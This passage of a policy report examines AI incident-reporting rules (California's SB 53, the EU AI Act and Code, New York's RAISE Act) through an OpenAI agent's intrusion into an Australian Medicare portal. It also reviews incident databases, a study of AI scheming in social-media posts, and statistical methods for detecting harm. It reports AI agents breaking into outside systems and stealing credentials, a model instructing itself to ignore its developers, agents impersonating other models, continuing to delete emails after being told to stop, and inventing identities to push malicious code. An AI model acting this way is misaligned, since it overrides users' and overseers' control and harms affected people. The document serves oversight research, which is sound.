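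- **Government systems:** agencies should train their staff in AI, strengthen basic security and make fewer systems reachable from the internet.
- **Expertise:** the AI Safety Institute should consider what capacity it needs for research and for testing models, and the government should encourage frontier AI companies to do safety work in Australia.
- **Crisis plans:** agencies in charge of national plans should consider how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover, and report by the end of 2026.

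The government accepted the first two recommendations, which committed it only to considering a reporting duty and new criminal laws. Some news reports went further. Jose, in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, wrote that Australia would require companies to report breaches. Albanese had encouraged that reading by telling journalists that the recommendations included mandatory reporting. He also promised that a bill planned for 2027 would create a regulator with the power to evaluate models and impose large penalties.

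The government therefore seems to intend to impose a reporting duty on companies, but it has not yet done so, and the duty's time limit and start date are undecided. The timetable has already slipped. In September, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for the digital economy, said the government wanted to introduce its AI bills before the end of the year. National AI standards, due by the end of the year, may come before the law. According to HeadTopics, Albanese said the standards would set out how companies must notify the government of incidents.

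Until a law takes effect, the companies decide whether to notify. Jose reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament in October and said they would welcome a legal duty. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that the company had searched its own records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. No Australian authority could readily check that statement without access to the records.

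The incident is also unlikely to lead to a prosecution. Marles said in September that it raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law, but the federal police later told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The proposed offence could make such cases easier to pursue, because a court would decide whether the company had taken reasonable precautions rather than what an AI agent intended.

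The review also recommended better sharing of information about AI incidents, which could shorten the nine-day delay inside the government. Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI noticed anything may depend on the new regulator, which Albanese said would oversee security controls throughout the development and deployment of AI systems. If the law gives it that power, the regulator could require companies to monitor internal tests as they run. It could then check the monitoring by staging a harmless intrusion and timing how long the company takes to notice.

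## Incident-reporting rules tested against real cases

No Australian law required OpenAI to report the Medicare intrusion. When the company found it in August 2026, California and the European Union already had rules on reporting AI incidents, and New York had passed a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's law probably did not cover the intrusion, New York's probably would not have covered it even if it had been in effect, and the EU's rules are ambiguous. These rules mostly require companies to report serious harm, and the agent caused little harm.

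### What the three laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
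- A "catastrophic risk" materialises. This means that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
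- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under the Act's definition, quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

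The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the fixed deadlines. The Code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to comply with the EU AI Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law closer to California's, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

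| | SB 53 | EU Act and Code | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour duty, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |

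The EU dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and the location of New York's office comes from the law firm Davis Polk.

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days begin when a company discovers a critical safety incident, so a company could argue that the period does not start until it knows someone was hurt. Under the Code, the period starts when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

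SB 53's penalties are weak. Every company above the computing threshold must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue.

The AI Act has a separate reporting rule, Article 73, for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. According to Latham & Watkins, the deadlines are 15 days, 10 if the incident may have caused a death, and two for widespread infringements. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains Article 73 but expressly leaves out general-purpose models. Article 73 also requires a company to inform the authorities before it alters a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. This requirement would be useful for general-purpose models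 too, because developers retrain experimental models all the time, and the version that misbehaved may no longer exist when an investigator asks for it.

### A White House demand and OpenAI's own policy

In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House working group, told AI companies to report and fix security incidents involving their models. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step. However, UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how the government would check compliance or what sanctions it could impose. The duty's legal basis is also unclear. Companies that value the government's goodwill may comply anyway, but they would have to guess which incidents count.

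The demand also cannot speed up a company's discovery of incidents such as the visa applications Claude sent to the State Department in May and August.

OpenAI's disclosure policy covers much more than any of the three laws. The company announced on 16 September that it would report unauthorised actions by its models, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems. The Standard (2026) reports that incidents can qualify without harming anyone or being part of a pattern, and that the policy applies from a model's development to its public use. One of the first six reports, which no law in the table would have required, described a model that published a document online during training and then cited it as a source.

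But OpenAI decides what to publish and when. It had known about the Medicare intrusion for five weeks when it announced the policy, yet the intrusion was not among the six incidents. Australians learned of it from their prime minister eight days after the announcement. OpenAI may have had a good reason to wait, because Services Australia had confirmed the weakness in its portal only the day before the announcement, and publicity could have helped other attackers. A legal duty to report privately to a government would not have created this conflict between disclosing the intrusion and protecting the portal.

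### Ten incidents and eight criteria

The best available test of reporting rules is the one by Gomez and colleagues. They designed a set of criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, and then worked through ten real incidents to see which would qualify. They started from 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI laws and from rules in fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight:

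1. **Causation:** was AI a cause of the incident, and how certain is this?
2. **Scope:** does an existing law exclude the incident, for example because it is military?
3. **Immediate escalation:** did a model help with a weapon of mass destruction, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, the incident escalates even without confirmed harm.
4. **Pattern:** does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
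5. **Harm:** what kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic")?
6. **Spread:** does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. **Irreversibility:** does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. **Near miss:** did a narrowly avoided incident expose a weakness that exists elsewhere?

An incident then gets one of three results. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

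| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok generate sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents exposes 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users show signs of psychological harm | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert |
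| Indian authorities disrupt an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn the authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| Pro-Kremlin websites plant disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

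Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria, which escalated five incidents, flagged two and discarded three. The results therefore do not show how many incidents SB 53 or the EU rules would catch. The researchers also chose well-known incidents and included no sample of routine malfunctions, so the test cannot show how often the criteria would raise a false alarm.

Two of the five escalations are also doubtful. The Grok images and psychological harm cases were both escalated for severity, yet neither reached level 4 in any category of harm. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the criteria contain no rule for combining scores. A stricter assessor could have escalated neither. The paper acknowledges that its severity scale has this gap and that other assessors might judge some cases differently.

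The ricin case did not meet the reporting rules because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the suspect already knew some toxicology. That standard seems too strict for a possible biological or chemical attack. A private alert would do little harm compared with such an attack, so a modest chance that AI had helped should be enough to justify one.

### Why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four features that cause existing rules to miss incidents. Their criticism is mostly right, though the legal texts differ from their account in a few places.

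Many rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the company that detects the danger cannot observe the harm. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer may notice the theft but never learn how the thief uses them. The paper argues for reporting before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when nobody can see both the danger and its result. WHO's list of diseases that countries must always report works similarly.

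According to the paper, SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as an incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. That wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections. The definition that governs companies' reports is narrower because it leaves out property damage.

The paper also concludes that only SB 53's clause on deceptive models applies without confirmed harm. This overlooks the EU's Code, which sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches and gives stolen weights and cyberattacks as examples, without mentioning any further harm. But the Code's deadlines apply to "serious incidents", and its glossary gives precedence to the AI Act's definition of that term. A company could therefore rely on the Act to avoid reporting an event that the Code lists. The Code is also weak on near misses, because it requires companies to pass on patterns they find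 in them only when these appear connected to a serious incident.

Rules that judge each incident separately can miss harm that adds up. Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. Any one image might score level 2 or 3 for severity, but together they would score 4 or 5. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident", so if a model carried out 200 unrelated cyberattacks that each did $10 million of damage, none would reach the $1 billion threshold, even though the total would be $2 billion.

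The EU's Code lets companies combine similar incidents in one report, but only if each is serious on its own. The report should give the number of incidents so that any increase stays visible. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, goes further and requires firms to add up incidents that share a root cause.

Some thresholds are too vague to apply. To report an infringement of fundamental rights, a company would have to identify every relevant EU obligation, decide what breaches each one and find signs of a breach in its own data. Few engineers could do that within 15 days. SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is clear but very high. The paper's example is a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but stays below both figures. The criticism is fair for that clause, but the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control require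 only one death or bodily injury.

DORA's thresholds are lower and easier to check. They include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, disruption lasting more than 24 hours, at least two EU countries involved, and a financial impact above €100,000.

Finally, most rules are written for incidents that have a beginning and an end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A company could not name the day this happened or declare it over. It is also unclear how many of these people would have shown the same signs without the chatbot.

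### Watching for abnormal changes

For such continuing harms, Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, in which a regulator or company sets a normal level of harm and reports when the figures depart from it. They describe three steps:

1. Agree on categories. OpenAI measures signs of psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic measures conversations that could leave users less able to think or act for themselves. Nobody can compare or combine these figures.
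2. Measure continuously. So far companies have published only occasional studies. Anthropic's covered 1.5 million conversations and found severe potential for this harm in fewer than one in 1,000, but the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.
3. Set tolerances. A company would report a sudden rise above the normal level, a sustained increase over a set period, or a harm that crosses a fixed limit.

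The choice of baseline matters a great deal when a harm grows steadily. Suppose the share of affected users rises by 3% every week, and a company must report any week that is 20% above the average of the previous four. Each week will be only about 8% above that average, so the company will never have to report, even though the share will have more than quadrupled after a year. If the company instead compares each week with a fixed starting level, it will have to report in the seventh week. A fixed level can become outdated, so it makes sense to use both baselines.

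The number of people affected should have its own limit, because it can double while the rate stays flat.

The proposal draws on three sets of banking rules, which support it to different degrees. The closest precedent is Basel II, an international agreement on bank regulation. It gave banks common categories for events that cause operational losses, which made it possible to compare banks and follow trends. The Bank of England requires firms to set "impact tolerances", the points at which disruption to a service becomes intolerable. These tolerances are a useful model for choosing a limit, but they apply to services that stop working and don't cover continuous harm.

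The paper also cites the European Banking Authority as a precedent for monitoring fraud losses against a normal level. But the guidelines it cites are for reporting major incidents, so they too are built around separate events. Watching for abnormal losses is still a sound idea.

AI regulators would find it harder to get started than banking regulators did. There are too few recorded AI incidents to establish what is normal, and AI companies hold most of the data on everyday use. Until several companies measure the same thing, each will in effect decide for itself what level is normal.

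Some harms would not appear in those data. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado point out that intelligence agencies and journalists discovered some state influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems. A reporting system for companies would need to be connected to the people who investigate such campaigns.

### Whether the Medicare intrusion would have counted

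In the Medicare portal, OpenAI's experimental model copied non-public files, retrieved credentials and wrote to a server, with no known harm to anyone.

Under SB 53, the first step is to establish whether the law covers the model. It probably does. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train this one, but the law includes models that a company has not released, and its report form asks whether an incident involved internal use. The next step is to compare the intrusion with the four kinds of critical safety incident:

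- **Access to weights:** no. The agent copied a government's files, not a model's weights.
- **Catastrophic risk:** no. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of conduct, but the damage was nowhere near the threshold.
- **Loss of control:** no. OpenAI had arguably lost control of the agent, but nobody died or was injured.
- **Deceiving the developer:** probably not. The agent got around the portal's restrictions, and nothing published so far shows that it deceived OpenAI to evade the company's own controls.

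SB 53 therefore probably did not require a report.

The EU's rules are harder to apply. The Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, but it is unclear whether that includes an experimental model that never reached the market. Even if it does, the intrusion fits none of the four outcomes in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. A statistics portal is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, the agent did not cause serious harm to health or property, and it does not appear to have infringed EU obligations on fundamental rights. The intrusion could still count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code, because the agent broke into a government system and obtained credentials. Cautious lawyers might have recommended reporting it, but OpenAI could have defended a decision not to.

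The RAISE Act was not in force, so it required no report. If it had been, the result would probably have been the same as in California. The amended Act uses the term "critical safety incident", and according to IRMI, the Act's report form has the same four items as SB 53's. An earlier version, summarised by Mondaq, was broader and covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in a way no user requested. That describes the Medicare agent well, although OpenAI could have argued that a break-in at a statistics portal did not suggest critical harm.

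These are the latest dates for a report if each rule had applied and OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on 12 August:

| Rule | Report required? | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not | 27 August | California |
| EU Code | Arguable | 17 August | EU AI Office |
| RAISE Act as amended, if in force | Probably not | 15 August | New York |
| RAISE Act, earlier version, if in force | Possibly | 15 August | New York |

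All these dates are well before 10 September, when OpenAI emailed Services Australia, but every report would have gone to a government other than Australia's. SB 53 lets California forward reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments or the owners of the affected system. An incident-reporting law could easily fix this by requiring companies to warn the victim at the same time as the regulator.

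The attack on Hugging Face fits the Code's five-day rule much better, because the agents broke into a company's production systems and used stolen credentials. It probably still falls outside SB 53, which requires death, injury or enormous damage unless a model deceived its developer. The OpenAI model that wrote itself instructions to ignore its developers is a closer match for the deception clause. OpenAI found out on 9 August, so a report would have been due by 24 August, and the public learned of the case in September. But California would have had to show that the behaviour deceived OpenAI and materially increased catastrophic risk. A rule that covered any unauthorised access to an outside system, whatever the damage, would be much easier to apply.

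### Objections to broader duties

Companies have reason to fear that an incident report could be used against them in a lawsuit, especially since California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, sued OpenAI in November over its loss of control of agents. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal notes that it is unclear whether this will hold in practice. SB 53 exempts reports from the state's public records law. Neither measure necessarily prevents a court from ordering a company to hand over what it knows.

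Aviation offers stronger protection. Gomez and colleagues cite international rules under which investigators examine near misses without assigning blame. A reporting law could similarly reduce penalties for companies that report promptly, as Australia is considering. That protection should cover reporting but not the conduct that caused the incident, or a company could escape liability for recklessness by reporting the incident.

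Confidentiality also means that outsiders learn less, and learn it later. CalMatters (2025) reports that companies' trade secrets may be removed even from the reports that California's legislators see. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish one anonymised summary a year. If the number of incidents of one type doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold between two summaries. Monthly counts would show this growth much sooner and need not identify any company.

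Another objection is that a broad duty would produce more reports than a regulator could read. Five reviewers who each assessed two reports a day, 220 days a year, could handle 2,200 reports a year. If companies reported 20,000 suspicious episodes, roughly the number that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were said to be investigating in September, the reviewers would need about nine years. A sensible rule would require individual reports only for a short list of dangerous events, such as the theft of model weights or a break-in at another organisation, and regular totals for the rest.

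Companies may also have to report the same event several times under different laws. California's SB 53 partly deals with this by letting the state accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule instead. New York's law has a similar provision.

Early reports will sometimes be wrong. Anthropic changed its explanation of its own incidents after six weeks, and OpenAI's first email to Services Australia was wrong about credentials. The EU's Code handles this by requiring reports in stages. In the initial report, the company describes the event, the harm and its response, and states what it does not yet know. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. An incident counts as resolved only once the company has adopted corrective measures, so the final report can be delayed. The updates matter more because the company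 must send them even before then. SB 53 permits companies to amend a report but does not require them to, so California could be left with an account the company knows is wrong.

Reporting laws also rely on companies to recognise their own incidents, and Gomez and colleagues point out that developers have the least incentive to report the incidents only they can see. Employees provide a partial check. SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against staff who disclose a violation, but it only protects those whose job includes assessing or managing safety risks. New York left whistleblower protection out of its final law.

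Regulators may lack the staff to use the reports they receive. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review companies' reports but doesn't require it to investigate them, and lets the office decide whether to read reports from the public. New York's approach is more promising because large developers will pay assessments that fund the oversight. New York could use that money to hire people who can tell whether a report describes a harmless fault or a model that is getting out of control.

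## Public incident databases and what they miss

Companies send most legally required incident reports to governments confidentially, so outsiders counting AI incidents must rely on public sources. The two best-known collections draw on the news. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts reports from anyone and has editors who maintain it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software to compile incidents.

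### How news stories become counts

As Sidhu and colleagues explain, the AIID counts allegations and near misses as incidents, as well as confirmed harm. Editors give each event a number and file news reports about it under that number. The database hosts several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry.

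A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology uses language models to classify the AIID's entries more consistently. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the 2026 World Disasters Report drew on the results. Better classification makes the entries easier to compare but cannot add missing incidents.

AIM gets its articles from Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, and combines articles about the same event into one entry. An AI system then writes a summary and decides whether the event was an incident, a hazard or only an update to earlier news.

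By the end of July 2026, the AIID's numbering had reached 1618, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). AIM listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards around mid-September, according to the OECD. AIM's total is about ten times as large partly because it includes hazards and because software can process far more articles than people.

Neither total is a good measure of the amount of harm, because entries differ enormously in size. Two Florida scams that used fake pictures of missing dogs have one AIID number each, as does an investment-scam network that used 15,500 web domains. AIM has a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for a news story about more than 300 incidents.

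The choice of unit can change a trend completely. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used a language model to search the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the 12 were of very different kinds:

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
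|---|---|---|---|
| Entries about individual people | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| All matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Estimated cases behind those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 times |

Three of the 2025 entries described safety tests. Another three each summarised many cases, including one based on an OpenAI statement about its users. A single company statement can therefore cover more cases than every other entry in the database.

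### What the news leaves out

News outlets favour sudden, dramatic events and rarely report slow or widely spread harm. The databases also mostly pick up events reported in English. The OECD observes that AI incidents have received more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether incidents have become more common. The number of reports can rise because more journalists cover AI, and the share can fall because they write more about products and stock prices.

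Editors' interests also affect which incidents are added to the AIID. Atherton's roundup of November 2025 covers 101 new incident numbers for the previous three months, and his next roundup covers 108. The numbering implies another 109 for February to April 2026, followed by 148 for May to July. At least 15 of the 148 came from Atherton's search of local news in Kosovo. Reports about AI-generated videos in Kosovo's election had led him to look for earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. Without those 15, the increase from the previous quarter would have been at most 22%, instead of 36%.

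The search improved the record, since incidents in small countries are easy to miss. It also shows that many more incidents may be missing from places where nobody has searched. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs in a country.

Many new entries describe old events. Of the first 122 entries in the May-to-July batch, only 41 are dated within those three months, and one is dated January 2020.

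Duplicate stories can inflate a count even when software merges articles. A fine, a lawsuit or a parliamentary hearing may bring an event back into the news months later. AIM labelled one event an incident because a privacy authority had imposed a fine, which its software treated as confirmation of harm. If the monitor already had an entry for the original violation, the same conduct could appear twice.

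The most serious gap for crisis detection is that news-based databases do not cover events inside companies until they become public. Newspapers could not report the Medicare intrusion, for example, until Australia's prime minister disclosed it three months later. Of the AIID's 148 additions for May to July, 11 concerned AI agents or cybersecurity. Atherton notes that several important cases from late July came too late to be included.

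Mengesha and colleagues treat the recorded harm as a minimum, which is valid only if the records are true. AIM has an entry headed "AI System Claude Fable 5 Leads to Mass Developer Layoffs at Software Company", but the OECD's summary attributes the claim to a viral Reddit post.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest interpreting a rising count by estimating exposure, the number of opportunities for harm, separately from harm itself. They call a trend "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is not, and "escalating" if harm per use is rising and exposure is not falling. If the plausible range for either quantity spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no answer. The rule is sensible, but for many AI harms it may leave a government with nothing to act on.

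### Incidents from public posts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) tried to get round the news by collecting incidents directly from users. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched posts on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. They were looking for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a model's users or developers. They worked in four steps:

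1. **Collect.** They gathered 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.
2. **Screen.** A cheap language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420.
3. **Score.** Claude Opus 4.6 read the posts and their screenshots and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of at least 5 meant that scheming, or something related to it, was more plausible than an ordinary error. After the removal of experiments, 895 posts qualified.
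4. **Merge.** Software grouped posts about the same event, and the researchers checked 14 widely shared cases by hand. This left 698 incidents.

In one incident, an agent that had lost access to the chat service Discord took over another agent's account and kept posting. In another, a user asked an agent to start Claude Opus, but the agent failed to do so and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse. The highest score, an 8, went to the coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer for rejecting its work.

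Shaffer Shane and colleagues' method is faster than editing news reports, and it finds cases that journalists ignore. They found that the AI Incident Database (AIID) had captured only a small fraction of their incidents. Both collections appear to include an OpenClaw agent that kept deleting a user's emails after she told it to stop. The AIID dates the event to 23 February 2026 but did not add it until May at the earliest.

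The monthly incident count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, implying a doubling time of about 52 days. Posts that passed the first screening grew only 1.7-fold and negative posts about AI in general 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints does not explain the trend. A 2.9-fold rise remains after allowing for the growth in screened posts.

The researchers' statistical tests show that the increase in daily incidents was too large to be chance, but not what caused it. The number of tasks people gave to AI agents is unknown. Developers released several new agentic models during those months, and a threefold growth in their use could account for the remaining rise without any model behaving worse. Users may also have become better at documenting strange behaviour.

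Later figures make steady exponential growth less likely. CLTR now runs the project as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from AISI. In August it reported more than 300 incidents for July, nearly twice as many as in June but close to the March peak, so the count must have fallen between March and June. Eastern Eye reports more than 1,600 incidents for 2026, mostly from software developers who use AI at work.

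The classification is another source of doubt. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents (516) scored exactly 5, and raising the cutoff to 6 would have left only 182. To check the scores, two experts rated 52 posts. Claude's ratings agreed with the experts' consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the researchers had chosen Claude because it did best of nine models on those same posts, so its 0.77 is probably slightly too high.

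A test on 52 posts is also too small to reveal a low error rate, which matters because real cases are so rare. If Claude wrongly accepted one in every 1,000 unsuitable posts, about 180 of the 895 reports would be mistakes. If the error rate stayed constant, though, this would affect the trend less than the total.

Some of the evidence could be fake, since screenshots are easy to alter. The researchers also admit that it is often hard to tell scheming from incompetence. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions. Their label "scheming-related" includes disobedience without concealment, so not all 698 incidents are cases of scheming.

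Public posts, like news reports, miss incidents that users don't see. The study period included January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during one of Anthropic's tests. No users were watching the test, so none could post a screenshot of it.

### Estimating how many incidents both lists missed

The overlap between two incomplete lists of incidents can indicate how many incidents are on neither. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many patients are missing from disease registries. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies of cancer, tuberculosis and HIV.

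Suppose one database lists 200 AI incidents, another lists 150, and 50 appear in both. The first database has found 50 of the second's 150 incidents, or one-third. If it also found one-third of all incidents, its 200 entries imply a total of 600. In general,

estimated total = first list × second list ÷ number on both

Together the two lists contain 300 different incidents, so an estimated total of 600 would mean that another 300 are missing from both. The 95% interval for that total is roughly 480 to 710, counting only random variation in the overlap.

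The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Two lists that draw on the same media violate this assumption, because a prominent story tends to reach both. If shared sources raised the overlap from 50 to 100, the estimate would fall from 600 to 300, even though the true number of incidents had not changed.

Incidents that never reach the news cause a further error. Suppose 1,200 incidents occur and newspapers report 600 of them. The first database includes a third of the reported incidents and the second a quarter, independently. Their lists then have 200 and 150 entries and share 50, as before. The estimate of 600 is correct for incidents in the news but misses the other 600, including every incident that stayed inside a company.

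Other problems push the estimate up. If editors described the same events so differently that nobody recognised 10 of the 50 matches, the estimate would rise to 750. The estimate is also too high when the two lists specialise in different kinds of incident, because fewer incidents appear on both.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. The AIID and CLTR's collection would be a better pair for this than the AIID and AIM, because CLTR gathers posts directly from users. But a post that goes viral often becomes a news story, so the two lists are still not independent. A researcher would also have to restrict both lists to the same kind of incident, which might leave very few matches. A third source, such as confidential reports to a regulator, would help estimate how strongly the lists depend on each other and would cover some events inside companies.

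### Detecting a pattern in individual reports

People who report problems with an AI system usually cannot tell whether others have had the same experience. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting harmful patterns across reports. As each report arrives, the method tests whether any group of people has submitted more than its expected share.

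Call the group's share of all users *m* and its share of reports *r*. The operator of the database chooses a factor β, the amount of over-representation to tolerate. For each group, the test compares two hypotheses:

- No alarm is justified: r is at most β × m.
- The group is over-represented: r is greater than β × m.

If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the question is whether it sends in more than 20% of reports.

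One version of the test works like a series of bets against the first hypothesis. It begins with an imaginary stake of $1 and updates it after every report:

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (x − β × m)]

Here *x* is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. The method adjusts λ based on earlier reports, but fixing it at 1 makes the calculation easier to follow. In the example, each report from the group then multiplies the stake by 1.8, and each report from anyone else by 0.8. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.

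The alarm sounds when the stake reaches the number of groups divided by the accepted chance of a false alarm. For one group and a 5% chance, that is $20. Someone who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The operator can therefore check after every report without raising the risk of a false alarm, as repeated checks with an ordinary statistical test would.

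If half of all reports came from the group, each pair of reports would multiply the stake by 1.8 × 0.8 = 1.44 on average, and the stake would pass $20 after about 17 reports. Watching ten groups at once would raise the threshold to $200, which would take about 29 reports, so testing many groups adds relatively little delay.

Over-representation among reports does not prove greater harm, since some groups may simply report more. Dai and colleagues handle this with the ratio of reports to harmful events. If a group's ratio is at most *b* times the average, then

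group's true risk ÷ average risk ≥ β ÷ b

With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, an alarm means the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. If the group might report twice as readily as others, an alarm at β = 2 is not evidence of extra harm. Underreporting is harder to notice. A group that suffers twice the average harm but reports half as readily will send in exactly its expected share of reports, so it will not trigger the alarm.

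Dai and colleagues tried the method on old reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk. But the researchers had selected reports that mentioned myocarditis, so using the test this way would have required someone to suspect that side effect already.

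Another simulation modelled complaints from people whom American lenders had refused a mortgage. When β was 1.2 and financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports to flag its first group, whose true risk was about 1.7 times the average. Raising β to 1.8 increased the number of reports needed to more than 16,000, so it makes sense to start with a low β and raise it later.

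The method needs individual reports about one system and a known population of users, so it does not suit the AIID or AIM. Dai and colleagues exclude catalogues of accidents. An AI company with a reporting button could use the method, and so could a regulator if the company disclosed who its users were.

The method's main limitation for crisis detection is that it compares groups. If harm doubled for everyone, each group's share of reports would stay the same. One way round this would be to treat versions of a model as groups. If a new version handled 10% of conversations but received 40% of complaints, the test would soon detect the disparity, although people may also complain more about anything new.

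The operator also has to list the groups in advance. An alternative is to let software group similar complaints and then see what they have in common. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes an early system, SCRIBE, that does this with clinicians' feedback to find errors that may affect patient safety.

### Counts and sampled rates

Public incident databases don't show how often AI agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many times the agents could have done so. In a set of test runs, that number is known. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* states that agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs, or 8.2%. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project,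 but the volunteer refused.

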